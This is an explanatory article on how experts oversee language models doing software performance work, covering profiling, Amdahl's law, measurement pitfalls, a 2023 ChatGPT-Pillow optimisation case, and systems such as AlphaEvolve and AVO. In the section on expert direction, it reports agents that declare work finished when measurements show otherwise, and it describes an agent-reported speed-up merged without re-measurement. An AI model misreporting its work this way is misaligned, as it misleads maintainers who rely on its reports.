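# Human oversight of language models in software performance work

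## How performance work is done and where a language model enters it

Performance work changes an existing program so that it does the same job with fewer resources, usually less running time but sometimes less memory, energy or money. *Language Models for Code Optimization*, a survey by Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025), gives a simple example. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop takes n steps. Replacing the loop with the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same answer in a handful of steps, however large n is. Real cases are usually harder, because the slow part may be anywhere in a very large body of code, the fix may depend on the processor, and reading the code is seldom enough to tell whether a change has helped.

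For decades, specialists did software performance work, and compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) automated some of the routine parts. In the last few years, people have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to suggest and write changes and, increasingly, to run the whole search for a faster version of a program. A person with performance knowledge, here called the expert, may direct that search, check its output, or decide whether to use the result. People in the field disagree about how much of this the expert still needs to do.

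### The cycle

The work runs in a loop: choose a workload, profile the program, find the bottleneck, change the code, check the output, measure again, decide.

A workload is the set of inputs and conditions under which someone measures a program's speed. Performance work starts with the workload because a program's speed depends on its task. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, traced live traffic on Alibaba's AI computing clusters and used it to build a catalogue of 30 operations. Five of them took about 64% of the processors' time. Tuning all 30 equally would put most of the effort into the 25 that took the remaining time.

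A profiler records where a running program spends its time or memory. A sampling profiler interrupts the program at fixed intervals and notes which function is running and which functions called it. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one that takes a hundred samples a second. A function that appears in 60 of 100 samples accounts for roughly 60% of the running time. The choice of profiler matters because some miss parts of the program. On one task in the numerical library NumPy, 80% of the running time went into creating small objects one by one in a layer written in C. Python's built-in profiler covers only the Python layer, so this work never appeared in its output.

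The bottleneck is the part of a program that limits its overall speed, and finding it means learning both where the program is slow and why. A profile may show that one function takes most of the time but not whether it does too much arithmetic, waits for memory, or runs too often. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort the usual causes in mature software into four groups. The build settings may be wrong, the calculations may not use the processor's parallel arithmetic instructions, the data may be poorly arranged in memory, or the program may divide its work poorly among processor cores.

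The change can be one line or a rewrite. Afterwards someone runs tests to check that the output is still correct, then times the new version on the same workload as the old. The usual measure is the speed-up, the old running time divided by the new, so 2× means the new version takes half the time.

Timing the software can be the slowest part of performance work. In *A2Optimizer*, Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to tune the software that delivers language models to customers. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, measuring one proposed change at five levels of load took about 1.3 hours on a server with eight GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Such measurements took up 18.8 hours of a 24-hour run.

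The last step is to decide whether to keep the change, drop it or work on it further, and then the loop starts again. Many candidates fail at this point. Of the 17 that Lee and colleagues' agents sent for measurement, 8 produced too little gain and 3 crashed or gave no usable timing.

### Where the model acts and where the expert can intervene

A language model can act at every step of this cycle. Gong and colleagues, reviewing work up to 2024, distinguish models that rewrite the code, models that advise a programmer, and models that predict whether a given change will pay. Coding agents combine these roles. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and in the loop that Lee and colleagues describe, such agents do nearly everything:

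1. A lead agent selects a candidate change.
2. A second agent writes the code for it.
3. The system tests the output and sends failures back with the error message.
4. It times whatever passes, under realistic load.
5. It rejects any candidate whose gain falls below a threshold and accepts the others.
6. After each acceptance it diagnoses the software afresh, because the bottleneck may have moved.

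People shape this loop beforehand by deciding which workload matters, how long a customer may wait for an answer and how large a gain must be to count. No person has a fixed place in the loop itself.

An expert who takes part can steer, correct or reject. Steering means redirecting the search, for example by supplying a workload closer to real use, pointing to a function that the profile missed, or telling the agent to look at memory instead of arithmetic. Correcting means getting a faulty proposal repaired, such as a version that runs fast but returns the wrong value for an empty list. Rejecting means refusing a proposal outright. Steering takes the least effort in the first three steps, before anyone has worked on an edit, while correcting and rejecting require a proposal. In practice these interventions overlap, since an expert who rejects an edit and explains why also steers the next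 attempt.

### Amdahl's law

Why the early steps carry so much weight follows from a formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument behind it in 1967. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) states it in the standard form:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that a change affects, s is the local speed-up of that part, and S is the speed-up of the whole program. If the original running time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s, so S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

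If a program runs for 100 seconds and an edit makes a 5-second part 38 times faster, the program then takes 95.13 seconds, an overall speed-up of about 1.05×. Halving the time of a 60-second part instead would cut the total to 70 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.43×. Even an infinitely fast replacement for the 5-second part would give only 1.053×, and making the 60-second part about 1.09× faster would match the first edit. The choice of where to edit can matter more than the quality of the edit, so a language model that writes excellent code for the wrong function can achieve a smaller speed-up than a mediocre programmer with a good profile of where the program spends its time.

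*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* also generalises the formula to a program in which every part has its own speed-up. The sum then contains each part's share of the original time divided by that part's s. This version shows why the bottleneck moves. After the second edit, the large part takes 30 of 70 seconds, or 43% of the total, and halving its time again would speed up the whole program by only 1.27×. The program has to be profiled again because the old profile was taken before the edits changed these shares.

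The speedup of one part of a program, s, can be much larger than the speedup of the whole, S. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports on model-written GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. One kernel made a preparatory routine in SGLang, a program for serving language models, run 4.78× faster, but the delay in full serving runs fell by less than 1%. If Amdahl's law accounts for the whole difference, the routine had taken at most about 1.3% of the time before the change.

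*FastKernels* (May 2026) is a broader study. Coding agents, including Claude Code, wrote kernels that ran up to 6.6× faster in isolation. After kernels that crashed or broke a model were removed, the rest gave overall speed-ups of 0.96× to 1.25× in eleven AI models under real workloads. The speed-up reached 2.2× in YOLOv10, a model that detects objects in images, where the rewritten kernels accounted for most of the running time. The 0.96× result is a slowdown, which Amdahl's law does not explain, because under that law a real local gain cannot cause an overall loss. Either the timing was noisy or some kernels were no longer faster outside the test bench. There is reason to suspect the latter because, as Lee and colleagues note, tests of single kernels use a narrow set of artificial inputs, and real traffic varies far more.

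### Why passing the tests cannot show a gain

Tests check whether a program's output is correct, so the slow version passes them too. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined performance fixes that agents proposed to public software projects, and they write in *Merged, Not Measured* that "a passing test cannot show the benefit of such a fix". Showing the benefit requires a measurement, which holds only for the machine and workload on which it was made. Cui and colleagues note that a change that makes code faster on one type of processor can make it slower on another. Lee and colleagues warn that a kernel tuned for a few simultaneous requests can run slower than the original when many arrive at once.

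The same program with the same input also rarely takes the same time twice. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007), in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, trace this variation in Java programs to several sources: the system compiles parts of the program while it runs, and those parts vary between runs; the operating system interleaves tasks differently; and the clearing of unused memory starts at different moments. They timed one benchmark 30 times with each of five methods of clearing memory. Comparing only each method's best run, a common practice then, would have suggested that the SemiSpace method clearly beat GenCopy. But SemiSpace had at least one excellent run and many ordinary ones. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals, which allow for variation between runs, overlapped, so the timings did not show a clear difference.

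Repeating a measurement deals with that sort of error, but not with the kind demonstrated in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009). The paper tested whether a compiler's higher optimisation setting made programs faster than the setting below it. For one benchmark, the researchers built the program 33 times, varying only the order in which the linker joined its compiled pieces. Depending on that order, the higher setting could appear to slow the program by 7% or speed it up by 8%, and each result was stable over repeated runs. In five of the twelve benchmarks, the order determined whether the higher setting appeared to help or hurt. In a separate small program, changing the size of an unused text setting in the operating system often shifted running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%. Such details change where code and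 data sit in memory, which affects how fast the processor runs the program. The paper recommends measuring in many randomly varied setups and looking at the spread of results.

Their processors are nearly two decades old, but the difficulty remains. Qi and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of rented cloud machines by Laaber and colleagues, in which the variation between measurements ranged from 0.03% to over 100%. Laaber's team could detect a 10% slowdown only when they ran the old and new versions on the same machine in random order. On such machines, noise could hide the 5% gain from the 38-fold edit, or create the appearance of one where none exists. A false speed-up is a measured gain that comes from noise or a flaw in the test and would not appear in real use.

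A real speed-up may still not be worth having, because it can make something else worse. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-offs. Storing results for reuse saves time but uses more memory. Spreading work over several cores shortens the wait but can increase the total work the processor does. Compression reduces network traffic but requires more computing, and some changes that reduce running time increase energy use. Readability also matters, though it can't be measured the way running time can. Maintainers may be right to refuse a patch that passes every test and saves 3% of running time if only its author can follow it.

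### Three arrangements

How much the expert can steer the work depends on how the person and the model work together. In a conversation with a chatbot, the model devises and writes the change, and the person does everything else. The person pastes in the code and perhaps a profile, reads the reply, copies the new version into the program, runs the tests, times the result and reports back. The model's only information about the workload is what the person enters. The process is slow, but the expert can steer it at every step.

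When a developer supervises an agent, the model runs and times the code itself. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a loop in which software executes the model's actions and feeds the results back until the task counts as complete. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with such agents and divided their supervision into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the reusable instructions for next time. Only one of the 19 brought a task about speed (an application's loading time), so the stages describe the supervision of coding in general. They fit performance work well enough, except that waiting can take hours when each measurement does.

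In the third arrangement, the agent submits a finished pull request, a proposed change to a code repository, which the project's maintainers merge (accept) or close. Unless someone directed the agent beforehand, it has already chosen the workload, which code to change and how to change it. The maintainers can ask for a repair or refuse the change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests that involved AI tools. With Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the requests, while automation authorised the merge in fewer than 0.1%. Nearly all the data come from the middle of 2025, and habits may have changed since.

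People can still merge a change quickly. Qi and colleagues present a case from the scheduling software Cal.com, in which the agent Devin rewrote a function that computes free appointment slots. Devin reported that the function's running time with hundreds of date ranges fell from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, an 85× speedup. This is the speedup of one function, the s in Amdahl's formula, and the gain for users depends on how often such requests occur and what else the program does in the meantime. Devin also added a test that fails if the function takes longer than 2 seconds. One maintainer suggested a limit of 1 second, but a version fourteen times slower than the one Devin described would still pass. A second maintainer approved the change and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived, though nobody reported running the measurement again.

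## A 2023 case in which an expert corrected ChatGPT-4 step by step

Work in a chatbot window leaves an unusually complete record of what an expert does, because the expert has to type every intervention. One of the earliest such records comes from a Deutsche Telekom hackathon on uses for language models in September 2023, where Andreas Florath, a programmer with more than thirty years' experience, tried to speed up part of a widely used Python library with ChatGPT-4. *LLM Interactive Optimization of Open Source Python Libraries* (Florath and Kiraly, 2023), published that December, describes the attempt and includes the code of several failed versions. As far as Florath and Kiraly knew, it was the first paper on people and language models optimising code together. Florath did all the work with the model. Franz Kiraly helped with the method and the writing, and has since withdrawn his endorsement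 of the paper.

### The function

The library was Pillow, which Python programs use to open, edit and save images. Its function `_getextrema` finds the darkest and brightest values in an image. It works from a histogram, a list of 256 counts for each colour band. Entry 0 holds the number of pixels with the darkest value and entry 255 the number with the brightest. A colour photograph usually has three bands (red, green and blue), so it has three such lists. For each band the function has to return the positions of the lowest and highest entries that are not empty. With the names changed for clarity, the original did it like this:

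```python
def find_extremes(counts):
    lowest = 255
    highest = 0
    for position in range(256):
        if counts[position]:
            lowest = min(lowest, position)
            highest = max(highest, position)
    return lowest, highest
```

The loop goes through all 256 entries whatever they contain, and at each non-empty one it updates the lowest and highest positions so far. The version that Pillow eventually adopted, with the same change of names, has two loops:

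```python
def find_extremes(counts):
    lowest, highest = 255, 0
    for position in range(256):
        if counts[position]:
            lowest = position
            break
    for position in range(255, -1, -1):
        if counts[position]:
            highest = position
            break
    return lowest, highest
```

The first loop counts up from 0 and the second counts down from 255, and each uses `break` to stop at the first non-empty entry. If the lowest such entry is at position a and the highest at position b, the two loops check (a + 1) + (256 − b) entries, or 257 − (b − a). For a photograph that contains both extremes in every band, they check 2 entries per band instead of 256, or 6 instead of 768 across all three bands. If the values run from 10 to 240, they check 27 per band. For an image of a single flat colour, they check 257 per band, one more than the original. If a band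 is empty, which can happen when a program masks out the whole image, both loops run to the end and check 512 entries, twice as many as the original.

### The conversation

Florath first steered the work by choosing the file. He relied on his knowledge of Pillow to pick one where an improvement seemed likely, rather than profiling a slow program. He uploaded the whole file with the request "Optimize it for energy efficiency". ChatGPT went through the functions one at a time, judged them "generally efficient" or similar, and offered some minor optimisations anyway. Florath typed "yes", which was the weakest kind of steering, but an expert who trusted ChatGPT's verdict would have stopped there.

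The first rewrite shrank the 12-line function to a single line that took `min(h)` and `max(h)` of each band. This returns the smallest and largest *counts* in the histogram, but the function should return the lowest and highest pixel values present. If an image has 3 pixels at value 10 and 7 pixels at value 200, the right answer is (10, 200), and the one-liner gives (0, 7). Florath's tests exposed the error, and he tried to correct it by asking ChatGPT whether the two versions did the same thing. It answered that the only significant difference was how they handled empty histograms. The correction failed because the question left ChatGPT to find the error itself, and it did not.

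Florath then narrowed the task by submitting only the inner function, again with a plain request to optimise it. ChatGPT replaced the loop over 256 entries with a loop over the whole list passed to the function. But Pillow stores the bands end to end, and the calling code passes everything from the start of the current band onwards, so for the first band of a colour image that list has 768 entries. The new loop ran on into the green and blue bands and could return a "brightest value" in the 700s, so Florath rejected it. The narrower request may have contributed to the mistake, because it left out the code that showed how long the list could be.

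For the third attempt, he guided the method by prompting ChatGPT to work in steps and compare each new version with the original. The resulting code discarded the empty entries and took the minimum and maximum of the remaining values, which were again counts. On sample data, the time for 1,000 runs fell from 13.26 seconds to 2.27, a 5.8× speed-up. In the same reply, ChatGPT reported the speed-up and said that the output did not match. The version was rejected because it failed ChatGPT's own test, and further attempts along these lines also failed to reproduce the original's output.

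At this point Florath wrote a version himself, doing the model's share of the work rather than steering, correcting or rejecting its output. He had noticed that the function always examined 256 entries when two might be enough, and he used Python's tools for searching a list from either end. According to Florath and Kiraly, his code was also wrong for some inputs. But the listing they print gives the right answer when traced by hand, even for an empty band, so they may have printed a repaired copy or misjudged the original. They still call this attempt the tipping point because it contained the idea that solved the problem.

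A version using NumPy came first and ran slower than the original. Converting a short Python list into a NumPy array probably takes longer than the faster arithmetic saves, and ChatGPT gave the same explanation after timing the code. Florath rejected this version because of the measurement and went back to Python's built-in types. In a separate conversation that did not include the original function, ChatGPT then produced something very close to it. The paper takes this as a sign that the original had a robust structure, but Pillow's source code is public, so the model may have learned the function in training.

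Florath then told ChatGPT that going through all 256 entries was wasteful and that the search could end at the first relevant one. ChatGPT answered with the two loops, almost exactly as they appear in the final version. Florath's explanation was the first of his messages to tell the model why the code was slow. His earlier messages had asked for more speed, pointed at a smaller piece of code or questioned an answer.

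Florath supplied the diagnosis, but ChatGPT's code was simpler and faster than Florath's own version. Florath had searched from both ends with a generator expression, a compact Python construction, while ChatGPT used plain loops. In a later comparison by Florath and Kiraly, the generator took 4.6 times as long as a plain loop when the first entry was already non-empty, and 1.33 times as long when the search had to go through all 256 entries.

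### A correction that rested on a faulty test

ChatGPT's version ended with a check, squeezed into one line, that the highest position was not below the lowest. Florath replaced this one-line conditional, known as a ternary, with an ordinary if-else, and the paper describes the change as "minor yet impactful". The evidence is a timing comparison of two small functions (names changed again):

```python
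def one_line(low, high):
    return low, high if high >= low else (255, 0)

def if_else(low, high):
    if high >= low:
        return (255, 0)
    else:
        return low, high
```

The two functions return different results for both inputs in the test. For (7, 100), the first returns (7, 100), but the second returns (255, 0) because its branches are the wrong way round. For (100, 7), the second returns (100, 7), but the first returns the nested pair (100, (255, 0)) because Python applies the condition only to the second item. Florath and Kiraly report that the ternary took 1.29 times as long on one input and 1.02 times as long on the other. Returning a fixed pair takes less work than building a new one, so the timings cannot show which construction is faster.

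The slip affects the paper's general advice that Python's one-line conditional is slower than an explicit comparison. It did not affect the code that Florath submitted, which has the branches in the right order. Pillow's maintainers soon pointed out that the check itself was unnecessary.

### Checking, timing and merging

Florath ran the old and new functions on 1,431,167 pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection used in AI research, and their outputs were identical for every picture. For each picture he timed 1,000 calls, repeated this ten times and kept the fastest result. The mean speed-up was 38.4×, with a standard deviation of 8.1. The most common values were around 40×, but the speed-up was only 1.5× for one greyscale picture and more than 90× for a photograph of an electrical installation. Georges and colleagues showed with Java that comparing best runs can mislead when two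 programs are close in speed, but run-to-run variation could hardly explain a difference this large.

The gain is smaller than the 128× that making two checks instead of 256 would give, because both versions also do fixed work, such as copying part of the list and calling the inner function for each band. Pictures that took the original longest tended to gain most (correlation 0.68), which fits the code. A photograph with many different brightness values makes the original call `min` and `max` many times, and it is also likely to have values near both ends of the range, where the new loops stop early.

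Florath (2023) sent the change to Pillow's maintainers as a pull request on 1 December. One of them asked to see the performance tests and their results, whereas no such request is reported in the Cal.com case. Florath posted a script that compared the outputs and timed both versions, along with part of its output for Pillow's test images. In that output, speed-ups ranged from 1.0× to 49×, and several simple drawings and other graphics gained less than 4×.

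An automatic check on the pull request *Optimize ImageStat.Stat.extrema* (2023) flagged one new line that no test had run. The line returned (255, 0) when the highest position was below the lowest, which can happen only for an empty band. An ordinary photograph always has pixels in its bands, so the test on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures is unlikely to have run that line either, despite its size.

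Andrew Murray, a Pillow maintainer who had not followed the search, proposed deleting the check. It was unnecessary because the variables start at 255 and 0, which is already the right answer for an empty band, and in any other band the highest position can't be below the lowest. Florath agreed, explaining that the check was left over from an earlier version that had needed it. Another comment led to a tidier way of building the list of results, and the maintainers merged the change on 6 December. Florath and Kiraly cite these edits as evidence that human experts matter. The edits support that claim mainly for readability, since the code was also correct with the check.

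### What 38× was worth to users

When Pillow released the change in version 10.2.0, its release notes put the average gain at 12×, about a third of the paper's figure of 38×, which is valid for photographs. The notes do not specify the images or the method. The difference could come from the workload or the type of average. The 22 speed-ups that Florath posted for Pillow's test images have an ordinary mean of about 24× and a geometric mean of about 14×. (The geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is the nth root of the product of n values.)

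Either figure applies only after Pillow has built the histogram, as the release notes make clear, and building it requires going through the pixels. Florath's script created the histogram before the timing began. His 38× is therefore the s in Amdahl's formula, the speed-up of one part. Nobody measured S, the overall speed-up, for a program that opens an image and requests its extremes. In a later version, Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageStat* also stores the answer after the first request, so a second request for the same image doesn't repeat the calculation. Florath removed an inefficiency in the function, but only a profile could have shown whether the function was a bottleneck in anyone's program.

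### Two further functions

Florath then turned to a neighbouring function, `_getcount`, which totalled the pixels in each band by adding up 256 entries with a general-purpose construction, `functools.reduce(operator.add, ...)`. ChatGPT had at first classed this function as efficient too, but an assistant prompted for Python optimisation immediately suggested Python's built-in `sum` and needed no correction. The mean speed-up on ImageNet was 2.99×. Florath (2023), in *Optimized ImageStat.Stat.count*, noted that the new code was also shorter and easier to read. The maintainers merged it the same day.

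According to the paper, this gain is "amplified" because other parts of Pillow, including the calculation behind contrast adjustment, call the same function. These callers also benefit, but by Amdahl's law each gains less than 3× because it also does other work.

The third function, `as_series` in NumPy, was meant to be hard to improve, since NumPy's developers have already tuned it heavily. It turns its inputs into arrays and checks that they are valid. ChatGPT proposed merging three checks into one loop, but its code had some small bugs. While reading the proposal closely, Florath noticed that the test for empty arrays first collected the sizes of all the arrays and then searched for the smallest. The final version looks at the arrays one by one and stops at the first empty one. NumPy's maintainers merged it unchanged after three days.

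On nine inputs taken from NumPy's documentation and tests, the new version cut running time by 1% to 9% when the arrays were valid, and by 4% to 30% when one was empty and the function reported an error. Valid input is the normal case, and stopping early cannot help there because the function still has to check every array. The small gain probably comes from no longer building the list of sizes. It is also about the size of the link-order effects that Mytkowicz and colleagues found, and Florath did not vary his set-up to rule them out. Florath and Kiraly report improvements of 1.2× to 38×, but the lower figure can only describe the error path, because the NumPy gain on valid input never reached 1.1×.

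### The repeats with a custom GPT and Google Bard

At the end of November 2023, before submitting anything to Pillow, Florath repeated the two Pillow cases with a newer ChatGPT. He used a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot with standing instructions, which he had set up to act as a specialist in Python optimisation. The NumPy detour came up again, but this model mentioned unprompted the benefit of stopping the loop early. It still needed help to use the idea well, including advice to look for the lowest and highest entries in two separate loops.

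The repeat took fewer rounds, which may mean that the model had improved. Florath and Kiraly say bias in the training data or in the experimenter could also explain this. Florath now knew the answer, so he could recognise a promising remark and pursue it, which he could not have done in September.

In early December Florath tried Google Bard, a rival chatbot, with no special preparation. Bard solved `_getcount` immediately. On `_getextrema` it proposed NumPy, timed the result and reported that the NumPy version was slower. Florath kept asking for another way to optimise the code, without giving any hint about the loop, and Bard eventually wrote a version that stopped early.

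Bard's result can't show whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it. The run came some days after the maintainers had accepted the changes, so the old and new code were both public. Florath and Kiraly do not know whether Bard had seen the code in training, and they advise great caution. Florath also skipped the usual checks on Bard's code because he had already tested the same solutions. If Bard did work out the answer, the result would weaken the case for the expert's diagnosis, because the only steering was a request to try again.

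### How much of the gain was the expert's

Florath and Kiraly conclude that the expert was "essential for success", and say that ChatGPT needed human guidance before every improvement. Their account of `_getcount` does not fit this, unless directing the model to a function counts as guidance. The claim is better supported for `_getextrema`, where ChatGPT failed repeatedly under general requests and succeeded once it had the diagnosis. But Florath ran the September conversation once, with one model, and did not compare expert guidance with simply giving the model more attempts and a reliable test of its output.

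He also did not try the same functions alone with the same effort, as the paper acknowledges. He had the idea of early stopping, and code for it, before ChatGPT wrote the two loops, so a programmer with his experience might have finished the job by hand in a few more minutes. But ChatGPT's wrong answers may also have helped him. The paper says that the improvements were not obvious to him at first, and that ChatGPT's faulty one-liner drew attention to what could be gained in this function.

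The paper deliberately excludes Florath's time and the energy ChatGPT used, on the grounds that these are spent once, while users benefit every time the code runs. This is plausible for a library as widely used as Pillow, although the paper did not measure energy use and assumed that it falls with running time. For a function inside one company's software, an afternoon of a senior programmer's time could easily outweigh the saving.

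Florath picked both source files himself, moved on to the second and third functions because the first had gone so well, and used his own judgement to decide when to stop. Every attempt succeeded, which is encouraging but gives no rate of success for other experts or other code. Florath acknowledges this and asks for controlled trials with a representative sample of experts. Larger collections of test cases have since appeared, including FormulaCode, by Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026), which contains 957 real bottlenecks from scientific Python projects, each with an expert's patch for comparison.

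## Three views of what the expert should do

In the Pillow case, Florath diagnosed the slow loop and tested the new versions, and the maintainers decided whether to accept the result. People who build optimisation systems around language models disagree about which of these jobs still needs an expert. Some want the expert to supply direction, because they think a model left alone soon stops finding anything new. Others want the expert to define the goal and the test and then stay out of the search. Companies that run the changed code in their own products tend to require a person to approve every change.

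### Direction from the expert

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the bluntest case that the expert should direct the model. Drawing on earlier studies, it argues that language models are poor at open-ended search. A model takes the nearest improvement its training suggests, stays close to the code in its prompt, gives up after a run of failures, or reports that it has finished when measurements show it has not. In one cited study, about 30% of the lines that agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

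Oliaro and colleagues think agents lack direction, "a hypothesis about where the remaining gap is". The usual remedy, giving the agent more information, does not address this in their view, because agents already have profilers, documentation and good code to study. Florath's first conversation with ChatGPT fits this description, since the model had the code but not the diagnosis.

Staying near the starting point limits performance most in GPU kernels. The fastest kernels depend on the layout of the whole computation: which threads load data, which ones calculate, and when each group waits for another. An agent can spend days tuning the details of one layout. A better layout may run slowly, or not at all, until nearly every part is in place, so an agent that judges each step by its timing has little reason to keep building it. An expert who knows that the better layout works can tell the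 agent to finish it.

Shui, Ma and colleagues at Baidu (2026) describe an arrangement of this kind in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*. They used it in the FlashInfer contest, a 2026 competition for fast GPU kernels, with coding agents that ran mainly on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Before the search, the engineers wrote the evaluation harness, the fixed program that builds each candidate kernel, checks its output and times it. They also collected good existing kernels and wrote instruction files on the limits of each task, how to profile, and what a candidate had to achieve.

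In each round, the agents start from a summary of the latest profile and write several candidate versions based on one idea about the bottleneck. The harness times these against the current best version on a few workloads. The best remaining candidate then runs on the full set of 19 to 128 workloads, depending on the task. If the average time falls and nothing breaks, a person approves the new version. The system records failures so that later rounds do not repeat them.

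The expert steers the search when it reaches a plateau, where further attempts bring no measured gain. At these points, Shui and colleagues switched between GPT and Claude, supplied a reference kernel or a manual, had other agents review the work, or moved the work to a different programming language. Every candidate still had to pass the harness. On all five contest tasks, the resulting kernels were faster than those from fully autonomous runs.

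### A goal, a test and a long search

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, put the second view into a diagram of their system at Google DeepMind: the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, marks the parts that the system may rewrite, and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop of proposing, evaluating and selecting:

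1. It draws a program from a database of earlier versions, with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background from the user.
3. A language model proposes edits. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied quantity and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ideas.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the new program, and it can run cheap tests first so that bad candidates drop out early.
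5. It stores the program and its score in the database.

AlphaEvolve's database favours high scores but also keeps programs of different kinds, so a slower program with an unusual design can stay available and later lead to a fast one. The designers use the software around the model to maintain this variety because a model tends to stay close to the code it is given. According to Novikov and colleagues, the method needs thousands of model replies, whereas their earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. They consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate.

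One result is a short rule for placing jobs on machines in Google's data centres. A machine with free memory but no free processor capacity can take no more jobs, so its memory goes to waste. For each machine that could run a job, let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

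The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The term m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use the same fraction of the free processor capacity and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3. One with 4 cores and 80 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with 72 GB of memory and only 2 cores to use it. Google tested the rule in a simulator and then introduced it everywhere. Later measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

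AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by an average of 23%, which cut training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, those figures are consistent with the kernel taking about 5% of training time. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed. In a third case, AlphaEvolve made a kernel for attention, the central calculation in most language models, 32% faster.

In the first two cases, a bad proposal could waste time but not produce a wrong answer. The placement rule only ranks machines that Google's software has already found able to run the job, and the search on the training kernel changed only the size of the blocks the kernel divides its matrices into. A bad change to the attention kernel could produce a wrong answer. AlphaEvolve checked each version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

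Defining the goal can itself take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that subject experts worked for many months to discover the constraints and scoring that led the system to valid solutions. A search that runs without people may therefore follow a great deal of human work.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, credits it with a 20% cut in the extra data that the database system Spanner writes to storage. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) in two days, which had taken people months. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote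 the payments company Klarna, which doubled the throughput of a large training system after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates. Both accounts are the seller's collections of successes, so they can't show how often a search finds nothing useful.

AVO, which NVIDIA researchers presented in March 2026, gives the model more of the loop. In AlphaEvolve, fixed rules pick the earlier programs and the model only writes the next one. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, write this as

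Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P))

where P is the collection of earlier versions and their scores. They replace it with

Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f)

where K is a library of manuals and existing kernels, and f is the scoring function. The agent decides which old versions to reread, what to profile and when to test, and it can make many attempts before it submits a version. The system keeps that version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far.

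Their main test used Claude Opus 4.6 on an attention kernel. Over seven days without human intervention, the agent tried more than 500 directions, and the system kept 40 versions. The researchers compared the result with cuDNN (NVIDIA's own library) and FlashAttention-4 (an open-source kernel). Experts had worked for months to tune both for the same GPU. For causal attention, in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, the new kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. For non-causal attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long inputs, but the difference on short inputs was within measurement noise.

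GPU threads run in bundles called warps, which share a fixed number of registers, the GPU's fastest storage. A profile showed that some warps had run out of registers and were using slower memory while others had registers to spare. In one change, the agent took 8 registers from each of eight warps and gave 8 to each of the other eight, which made non-causal attention 2.1% faster. Performance engineers make adjustments like this by hand, usually after long study of the processor.

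These results count against the claim that a model soon runs out of ideas, but the agent had the source code of FlashAttention-4 in its library, and its first register allocation followed that kernel's pattern. The researchers also used the same input sizes for the search and the final comparison, which favours the new kernel. They partly answered this objection by telling the agent to adapt the kernel to a related form of attention. After 30 minutes' work, the adapted kernel was also faster than cuDNN, by up to 7.0%.

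The search also stalled at times, and a supervising part of the software then reviewed the history and suggested new directions. AVO therefore automates the job that Shui and colleagues give to the expert. Oliaro and colleagues see the 500 directions behind 40 versions as a result of searching without good guidance. But computing time may be cheaper than an expert's time, and for a kernel that runs constantly in thousands of data centres, even a 3% gain could pay for a long search.

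Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeKernel*, make the stronger claim that, as models improve, even "a naive agentic loop" beats human experts on many kernels. They still found that agents often settle on a kernel's layout early and then only tune it, which is close to what Oliaro and colleagues describe. To address this, they use two agents, one to design the layout and one to write the code. When progress stops, the designer receives the measurements and can start again with a different layout. With Claude Fable 5.1 as designer and Claude Opus 5 as programmer, the system matched or beat its reference kernel in 25 of 29 configurations. The geometric mean speed-up was 1.10×, counting only the best run for each configuration.

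### A person's approval for every change

Tests of a faster program cover only the cases that people thought to include, and its running time doesn't show whether the team will understand the code next year or whether another program relies on behaviour that the change removes. The code's owners may know, and they have a reason to look closely because they will have to maintain the program and repair it if it fails. In early 2025, Gong and colleagues called collaboration between people and models essential because models gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made things up.

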